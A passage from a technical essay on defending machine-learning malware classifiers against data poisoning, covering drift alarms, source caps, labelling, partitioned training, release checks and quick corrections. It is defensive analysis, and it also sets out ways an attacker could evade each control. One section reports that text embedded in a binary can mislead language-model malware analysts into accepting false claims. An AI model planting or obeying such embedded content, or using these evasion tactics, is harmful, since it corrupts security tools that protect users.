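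Both sources have weaknesses. Malware authors can appeal correct detections, and outsiders can send false reports from machines they control. Batchelder and Jia list fake customer data as a way to corrupt a file's reputation, and Microsoft began monitoring customer data for anomalies. Unusual reports can be genuine, though. Machines that connected through Tor seemed to be infected four times as often as others, which could reflect who uses Tor.

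### Bursts of similar files

The signals described so far appear only after a model has changed. A burst of similar borderline files can give a warning before retraining. The vendor might look for files that share a source, have similar code and score near the threshold, particularly if they have never appeared on a customer's machine, like the crafted files sent to Microsoft.

Innocent explanations are common. *Trident* mentions that malware authors test drafts on public scanners. These drafts would also be similar, unseen by customers and often close to the threshold. Legitimate developers may also upload unreleased builds to check for false alarms. A later release would make either explanation more likely, but the vendor may have to retrain before it sees one.

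A patient attacker can also avoid creating a burst. Ghiani and colleagues cite an estimate of about 450,000 new malware samples a day. Spreading 500 hostile files over 100 days would add five a day, so the vendor would have to group files by similarity over months to connect them. The attacker could make that harder by varying the files. The attacker could also run a few of the files on machines with the vendor's product installed, so that those files no longer looked unseen.

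### Drift detectors as alarms

Drift detectors respond to change in general, so they might also detect poisoning. The most common kind monitors a model's error rate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that this has limited use for malware because it needs correct labels immediately, and they usually arrive late. A vendor that waited 90 days for settled labels, as the makers of EMBER2024 did, would be about three monthly releases behind. If false positives rose 5% with each release, they would have risen by another 16% in the meantime.

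Other detectors avoid the delay by measuring how unusual each new file is. Transcendent, one of the two that Yang and colleagues in Toronto tested, calculates how well a file fits each class. The fit is the share of training files in the class that are at least as unlike the rest of the class as the new file is. The detector then combines the results:

score = fit to the predicted class × (1 − best fit to any other class)

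A low score indicates drift. An ordinary clean program might have a fit of 0.6 to the clean class and 0.001 to the malicious class, and score about 0.6. A near-boundary file with fits of 0.05 and 0.04 would score 0.048. Transcendent should therefore detect an influx of such files. CADE would detect them only if they were also far from the centres of both classes.

These detectors were designed to choose files for analysts. To use one as an alarm, a vendor would need to count how many files fall beyond a fixed cut-off, because a list of the 500 most unusual files is full even in a quiet month. The vendor should also keep an old version of the drift detector, because a retrained one may treat earlier hostile files as part of normal software. An attacker may be able to design files that evade the detector altogether, as Yang and colleagues showed with their hidden markers.

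After an alarm, the vendor still has to find the cause. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes isolated poisoned examples from a coherent group that imitates a genuine new trend. Isolated examples should not trigger a drift alarm, although they can disrupt the model's adaptation to real change. A coherent group can trigger false alarms and get past filters that look for outliers. A group of near-boundary files that share a packer would look much like a new malware family.

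CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. According to the guidance, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. That rule may be reasonable for careless attackers, but a patient one could keep changes gradual enough to look like drift indefinitely. Natural change can also be sudden, as when customers adopt software built with a new development tool.

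Even detecting a gradual change requires reliable dates. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* lists reliable timestamps among the requirements for drift research. A vendor can use the date it received each file, which a sender cannot backdate.

A steady rise in false positives on a fixed set of old clean files is more suspicious than a rise on new ones, because it cannot be due to changes in the clean software being tested. It can still come from legitimate changes in the training data. If malware authors start copying the traits of ordinary installers, correctly labelled samples of their malware will raise the installers' malware scores just as a poisoner's files would.

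The vendor could retrain the model without the suspect files and check whether the false positives drop by more than the normal variation between training runs. This would show whether the files caused the false positives, but not whether anyone submitted them for that purpose.

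## Controls on training data, updates and releases

Alarms often reach a vendor months late and without indicating the cause. A vendor can also use controls on collection, labelling, training and release to limit in advance how much an outsider's files can change the next model. Researchers have hardly tested these controls against a slow rise in false positives, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other attacks or from arithmetic.

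### Collection

The basic control is a record of where each file came from. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance that CISA announced, recommends logging the origin of training data, and every later change to the data, in a signed, append-only database. It also advises organisations to check a dataset before taking it in, sign it on arrival, and consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that it contains nothing known to be compromised.

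Signing a file on arrival proves only that nobody has altered it since, so the crafted files that Microsoft received in 2013 would have passed a signature check. The record of who supplied each file is more useful later, when a vendor wants to find everything else that a suspect sender supplied and retrain without it.

Companies also lose track of where files came from as they pass them on. Batchelder and Jia report an investigation into how two crafted files reached AV-Test. It found that vendors gave samples to aggregators, which shared them with testers, who ultimately trusted the vendors. Microsoft responded by adding a statement of origin to its requirements for sharing samples and supporting a cross-vendor working group. For one of those files, an accurate statement would have shown that it was uploaded anonymously and had never been seen on a customer's machine, which is a good reason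 for caution.

A vendor that knows where its training files come from can cap the share from each source. In the one-dimensional example, the attacker's share of the malicious-labelled files determined where the threshold settled. If anonymous uploads can make up at most 10% of those files, the threshold cannot settle below 2.84, where the false-positive rate is 0.22%, even if the attacker supplies every anonymous upload.

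The cap should also cover analysts' time. In the earlier active-learning example, 500 hostile files took about 182 of the month's 400 labels. A limit of 10% per source would cut that to 40 and leave 360 labels for genuine files. But if the attacker splits the files among five accounts, each account gets only about 36 labels and stays under the limit. Accounts are easy to create, so the vendor would have to cap whole categories, such as all anonymous uploads together. That cap would also discard some of the genuine malware that arrives by the same route.

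Removing near-duplicates weakens attacks that rely on many copies of one program. Yang, Wang and colleagues, who built Bi-Iocane, advise vendors to group similar files by fingerprint, structure or learned features, then limit the number of files from each group or the group's weight in training. Public datasets need deduplication even without an attacker. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found one malware class in which all 142 images formed a single near-duplicate cluster. In another collection, 19 programs appeared as both malware and clean software.

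Training data is worth checking for near-identical files with opposite labels. If it contains five copies of a program labelled malicious and one original labelled clean, a model that cannot tell them apart is pushed towards an 83% probability that the program is malicious. Keeping one file per label reduces that to 50%, and sending the pair to an analyst may remove the false label altogether. The vendor shouldn't delete the file labelled malicious automatically, because malware authors also hide real malware inside genuine installers. The vendor can find a conflict only if it already holds the original. Deduplication also does little against varied files that share only a packer, and an attacker who wanted ordinary software in general to be flagged as malicious would more likely use those.

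The vendor can also give less weight to files that have never appeared on a real machine. Suppose that hostile files make up 30% of the malicious class, that none has appeared on a customer's machine, and that such files get a tenth of the normal weight. If customers have met all the genuine malware, the attacker's effective share is

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 4.1%

and the false-positive rate in the one-dimensional example settles at 0.17% instead of 0.67%. If half the genuine malware is unseen too, the rate settles at 0.19%, but the vendor then learns very little from that half, which probably includes its newest samples.

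An attacker can evade this control by running the files on machines with the vendor's product installed. Microsoft would lose almost no data by ignoring reports sent through Tor, since only one in 100,000 of its reporting machines used Tor in 2013. But attackers could avoid that filter by using an ordinary connection.

### Labelling

After the 2013 attacks, Microsoft changed its automation rules to stop giving "credit" for other vendors' detections. This removes the easiest way for one company's mistake to become another's training label, but it also discards useful information, because other vendors are usually right.

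Many researchers instead require more engines to agree. *MH-1M* (2025), an Android dataset that labels an app malicious at four detections, reports that a higher threshold makes labels more reliable but significantly reduces recall. Engines can also agree on a wrong label, and *AndroTruth* (2025) warns that tools for combining their verdicts may spread a shared error. *AndroTruth* instead takes malware family names from expert reports. These labels depend less on the engines, but experts write about few samples, most of them malware.

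Clean labels also need evidence. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of macOS malware, found files that had no detections but that others later linked to malicious behaviour. It therefore reserved its most trusted clean label for files with positive signs of trustworthiness, and 29.0% of the dataset received it. A vendor that used only such files as clean training data would have a reliable clean class but might leave out the little-known software that most needs protection.

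Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend looking more closely at files on which antivirus engines disagree, whose detection count is near the cut-off, or whose label changes abruptly. Their own attack would often avoid these checks because the clean programs they altered drew far more detections than common cut-offs require, and a newly uploaded file has no earlier label to change.

Review therefore has to cover files whose classification looks settled as well as borderline ones, and there are far too many for people to review alone. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that VirusTotal receives more than two million samples a day, and that fewer than 1% of new files ever got a full manual analysis, even in large operations.

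Automated analysts could cover more files. In August 2025, Microsoft presented a prototype called Project Ire that reverse-engineers a program without any clues about its origin or purpose (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains that a language model calls decompilers and other tools, summarises the program's key functions, and records its findings in a log. Another tool checks the final report against that log. In one example, it flagged an unsupported claim that a function was meant to hinder debugging.

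| Files tested | Flagged files that were malicious | Malware found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The hard files are more like files near the clean-malicious boundary, because no automated system at Microsoft could classify them and they were waiting for human experts. The three percentages imply that about 55% of them were malicious. At that rate, Project Ire would have flagged roughly 580 malicious files and 70 clean ones, and missed about 1,640 malicious files. Its malicious verdicts could be used as training labels if a person checked some of them. Its clean verdicts would be too unreliable, because nearly half of the files it passed as clean were malware.

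Those malicious verdicts would also become less reliable if the queue held more clean files. If 100 of 1,000 files were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, the system would flag 26 malicious files and 36 clean ones. An attacker could cause this by filling the queue with harmless borderline programs.

VirusTotal's Code Insight gives up some depth for speed by extracting only the most informative parts of a program and using a language model to write one summary. On 18 October 2025, Quintero and colleagues ran it on 9,981 Apple programs that were new to VirusTotal. It flagged 164, while one or more conventional engines flagged 67. Their review found that 30 of those 67 were false positives from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft confirmed and corrected on 31 October. If a training set had labelled a file malicious whenever at least one conventional engine flagged it, at least 30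 of the 67 malicious labels (about 45%) would have been wrong.

Code Insight also made mistakes, including a false alarm on a component of a legitimate decompiler. Quintero and colleagues do not give an overall error rate. Many of the nearly 100 files that only Code Insight flagged were adware, licence-key generators and similar software, whose status experts dispute. A vendor that trained on all of them as malware would move its classifier's boundary towards potentially unwanted programs, even without an attacker.

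There is little evidence on how often language models used as malware auditors wrongly flag clean software. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) tests them on 230 malicious apps and only 25 clean ones, so one mistake on a clean app changes the false-positive rate by four percentage points.

An automated analyst is also a new target, because it reads material that the attacker wrote. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that content inside a program can mislead language models that analyse it. Part of the problem is that several tools may report the same piece of the file, which then looks like independent evidence. On identical draft reports, a check that counted each tool's output separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims, while one that grouped the outputs by origin accepted none and kept all 40 true claims. The same reasoning applies to antivirus engines that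 copy each other.

Perfect labels would not stop the form of the attack that uses disguised malware. The correct label for those files is malicious, and the attack depends on that label, so a better analyst would only ensure that they receive it.

### Training

Many defences filter training data on the assumption that hostile examples look different from genuine ones. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's guide to attacks on machine learning, says that such filters work better when the attacker supplies a large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. It cites experiments in which two such filters failed to stop attackers from poisoning malware classifiers with correctly labelled examples.

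The guide also describes attacks on a whole subpopulation, meaning all examples that share certain features. Programs built with one packer would be such a group. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the number of files required is proportional to the size of the group. This is worrying for unusual software, because a small group takes few files to poison. Researchers have also proved limits on what any defence can do against these attacks.

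In 2008, Nelson and colleagues proposed a more direct test of whether a training file makes the model worse. The vendor trains one model with the file and one without it, compares them on trusted files, and discards the file if it lowers accuracy. The test doesn't require the file to look strange, but it takes a lot of computing, and in slow poisoning each file has very little effect. If 1,000 hostile files together raise the number of false positives on 100,000 clean files from 100 to 105, each one adds an average of 0.005, which no test would find.

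The vendor could test everything from one sender as a batch, but even five extra false positives would go unnoticed among the verdicts that change in an ordinary update. The rule may also reject files that the vendor needs. For example, genuine malware that imitates installers can raise the scores of a few real installers, but if the vendor leaves it out of the training data, the classifier will miss that malware. The rule also failed to detect Suciu and colleagues' altered Android apps in every run it finished.

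Yang, Wang and colleagues tested six defences against Bi-Iocane, using 100 altered files for each of 60 target programs. The table shows the share of targets that the detectors still misclassified.

| Defence | What it does | 13-engine labels | Defender labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.08% | 97.92% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes files that stand out in the main pattern of variation | 86.67% | 93.13% |
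| Sphere and slab filter | Removes files far from the centre of their class | 86.19% | 90.42% |
| Beatrix | Removes files with unusual combinations of features | 83.10% | 88.75% |
| Loss-based filter | Removes files whose labels the model fits badly | 82.14% | 88.54% |
| SCAn | Looks for a class that contains two distinct groups | 84.29% | 92.50% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Trains models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote | 86.38% | 88.88% |

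No defence comes close to stopping the attack. For the defended models, the published averages differ by up to two points from averages calculated from the individual detectors' results, but the conclusion is the same with either set. Each of the five filters removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Hostile files made up less than 4% of each class, so a filter that ranked files well could have removed all of them.

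Loss-based filtering did best on average because it cut the attack's success against one image-based detector from 100% to 55%. Against one of the raw-byte detectors, it slightly increased the attack's success. The figures also combine malware passed as clean with clean software flagged as malicious, so they do not separately measure how well each defence prevents false positives. Yang, Wang and colleagues did not test the removal of near-duplicates, although they recommend it and it seems better suited to an attack built on copies.

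A vendor can outweigh hostile files with recent clean software from sources that outsiders cannot influence, rather than search for the hostile files. Suppose that 30 hostile files and 10 clean installers fall into the same leaf of a decision tree, so that 75% of the files in the leaf are labeled malicious. If the vendor adds 90 recent installers obtained directly from developers it trusts, that share falls to 23%. The added installers also lower the scores of any real malware in the leaf. A bigger problem is finding such installers for thousands of small developers. If the vendor let anyone submit clean software, attackers would have another way into the training set.

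Partitioned training is the only one of these approaches with a mathematical guarantee. The vendor divides its files into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains a model on each, and takes a vote. One added file falls into one part and can change at most one vote. Suppose that 101 models vote on an installer, with 80 for clean and 21 for malicious. To reverse the verdict, the attacker must change more than

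(80 − 21) / 2 = 29.5 votes

so 29 hostile files cannot do it, whatever they contain. An installer that wins by 52 votes to 49 has a guarantee against only one hostile file. Protection is therefore weakest for the near-boundary software that the attack is most likely to harm.

A vendor mainly concerned about false positives can require 90 malicious votes for a detection instead of a majority. The installer with 21 malicious votes is then safe from 68 hostile files, and the one with 49 is safe from 40. However, this makes malware easier to hide, because a sample with 95 malicious votes escapes detection once six of them change.

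The guarantee also covers few files compared with the number an attacker could supply. Dividing EMBER2024's training set into 101 parts leaves about 26,000 files for each model, which would probably make the models less accurate. An attacker who supplied 0.1% of the whole set would still have about 26 files in each part. Yang, Wang and colleagues used only five parts. With five votes, even a unanimous verdict is guaranteed to withstand only two altered files, far fewer than the 100 altered per target.

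A vendor could make partitioning more effective by putting all similar files, or all files from one sender, in the same part of the training data. A hundred near-copies of one program could then change only one model's vote. An attacker could get around this by varying the files or the accounts, as with caps and deduplication, but using all three controls together would make that harder.

### Release

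The final check before release is a limit on false positives in the trusted clean set. It needs to be paired with a minimum detection rate, or the vendor can pass by raising the threshold and missing more malware. A limit on the total change since a frozen reference model also catches small increases that would each pass on their own. The NSA guidance calls for retesting a model whenever it takes in new data or user feedback, which would cover monthly retraining and corrections between releases.

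Clean-file checks were already routine in 2013. Batchelder and Jia list large collections of clean files, a validation process for signatures and live monitoring among the safeguards Microsoft knew how to use before attackers turned to data as a means of attack. The printer software error still reached customers despite these safeguards. Microsoft then limited the damage that one bad file could do. It set up its automation to detect crafted clean files and give them only static signatures, which had to match a long cryptographic fingerprint instead of a short checksum. Batchelder and Jia gave no figures on how well this worked, but a signature that matches a single file can hardly block a whole product. A classifier has no equivalent way to limit the damage, because every training file can affect the scores of others.

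A staged rollout gives the new model to a small group of customers first, so the others wait longer for better detection. In the earlier example, poisoning caused the model to block 2,000 programs with 50 users each. If the vendor randomly chooses 1% of machines, about 40% of those programs will have at least one user in the group, and about 800 blocked programs will appear in the quarantine reports. If instead each program is used at only one company and the vendor chooses 1% of companies, only about 20 will appear. The vendor should spread the test group across many organisations.

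If the reports look bad, the vendor can roll back to the previous model. This works much better against a sudden failure than a slow one. After 15 releases that each raised false positives by 5%, going back one release reduces the expected count only from 208 to 198. Undoing most of the damage means going back a year or more and losing what the model has since learned about malware. The vendor can instead remove the hostile files and retrain, but must first find them. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces a known misclassification back to the training examples responsible. A record of each file's source would then help the vendor find others from the same sender.

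### Quick correction of single false positives

If a classifier wrongly blocks a customer's payroll tool, the customer needs a fix before the next model is released. The usual fix is an allowlist, which exempts a file by its exact fingerprint. Raff, Filar and Holt (2020), in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, say that this suits programs that rarely change but is mostly futile for Office documents, whose fingerprints change with every save.

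Researchers studied 58 harmless documents with macros (small programs embedded in Office files), mostly from two widely used financial tools. A production detector had repeatedly flagged them through several versions. No practical threshold could fix these false positives, because the documents' scores ranged from near 0% to near 100%.

Their remedy makes the smallest change to a linear model that gives the reported file a safely clean score. In the notation used earlier, with a target score of −1, the change to the model's weights is

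change in weights = −((1 + f(x)) / (x·x)) × x

If the file scores 2 and x·x is 10, the update subtracts 0.3 times the file's features from the weights, and the score falls from 2 to −1. The update also lowers the scores of other files with the same features. A malicious document that scores 1 and has an overlap x·z of 5 with the corrected file falls by 1.5, to −0.5, so the classifier misses it.

Raff and colleagues presented the 58 documents one at a time and corrected each error as it occurred. Across 200 random orders, the model's error rate averaged 4.33%, or about 2.5 mistakes per run, and it never made more than five mistakes in a run. Without corrections, the same model's error rate was 58.62%. With ordinary gradient training, which makes smaller adjustments, the error rate was still 26.46%.

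At the original threshold, the corrections reduced the share of malicious documents detected from 58.35% to 28.17%. Recalculating the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate restored detection to about 58%, with all 58 difficult documents still classified as clean. The original decision-tree detector, which this method cannot adjust, caught 99.65% of malicious documents at a similar false-positive rate, but it flagged all 58 of the difficult ones. Raff and colleagues therefore suggest switching a customer to the correctable model only after a serious false positive, and returning to the decision-tree detector when a later version of it classifies that customer's files correctly.

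Ghiani and colleagues address the same problem during ordinary retraining, with methods meant to stop an update from reversing correct verdicts. These methods might reduce the number of emergency corrections, but by making verdicts harder to change, they could also slow the removal of errors that poisoning had already caused.

Someone can abuse quick correction by reporting malware as a false positive, which makes similar malware harder to detect if the report is accepted. Raff and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks, but they simulated wrong corrections by swapping the labels of training files, and some of these did severe damage. They propose estimating the damage before accepting a correction by checking the adjusted model against 1,024 cluster averages that summarise the training data. The estimate closely tracked the real change in AUC. They always compare the adjusted model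 with the original one, so that small changes cannot add up to a large one unnoticed.

A limit on how much a correction may lower AUC should block one that ruins the whole detector, but not necessarily one that hides a chosen family. If a family makes up 1% of malware, missing it completely lowers AUC by at most 0.01, well below the 0.05 that Raff and colleagues mention as a possible limit. Their corrections at least apply only to the customer who made them. If a vendor fed every accepted appeal into its global model, one false report could affect every customer.

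Honest false-positive reports may also help an attacker. If poisoning has raised the scores of packed installers, customers will report the legitimate ones that are flagged, and each correction may let through malware that uses the same packer. For Windows programs, exempting a file by its exact fingerprint is therefore the safer first response because it changes no other verdict, although it fixes only one version of the program.

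### The cost of caution

Most of these controls make the vendor wait longer for new data or use less of it. If a vendor retrains monthly and new malware families appear evenly through the month, a new family enters training after 15 days on average. Holding every file for 30 days while its label settles raises the average to 45 days.

On the day a new data-stealing macOS program arrived in Code Insight's test, no antivirus engine flagged it. Three engines flagged it after nine days and eleven after ten, so a rule requiring five detections would have taken ten days to label it malicious. Another sample, a malicious add-on for jailbroken iPhones, still had no detections after 16 days, so a vendor that relied on engines would probably have recorded it as clean.

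Waiting before training on new files corrects some labelling mistakes. Microsoft took 13 days to fix its 30 false positives, so a 30-day hold would have kept those wrong labels out of a training set. But a hold does not protect against disguised malware that is correctly labelled, because its label only becomes more certain with time. Retraining less often doesn't help either if the attacker keeps supplying the same share of the files. It helps only against an attacker who sends a fixed number of files, because those files then make up a smaller share of the training set.

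If the vendor left out all borderline files, it would often lose the training examples it most needs. More than half of Microsoft's hard files appear to have been malware. When Herzog and colleagues kept altered malware out of the detectors' training data, several detectors missed nearly all of it.

A vendor can avoid part of the conflict between updating quickly and checking training data. It can block newly confirmed malware at once with signatures that match only those files, and retrain the classifier later on files with better labels and known sources. The EMBER2024 results suggest that delaying retraining by a few weeks only slightly reduces detection of familiar kinds of malware. This approach works less well for new families in which every copy is different, because a signature for one file misses the next and the classifier has not yet learned the pattern. For those families, the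 vendor has to choose between training early on files it has not fully checked and leaving its customers exposed until it has checked them.
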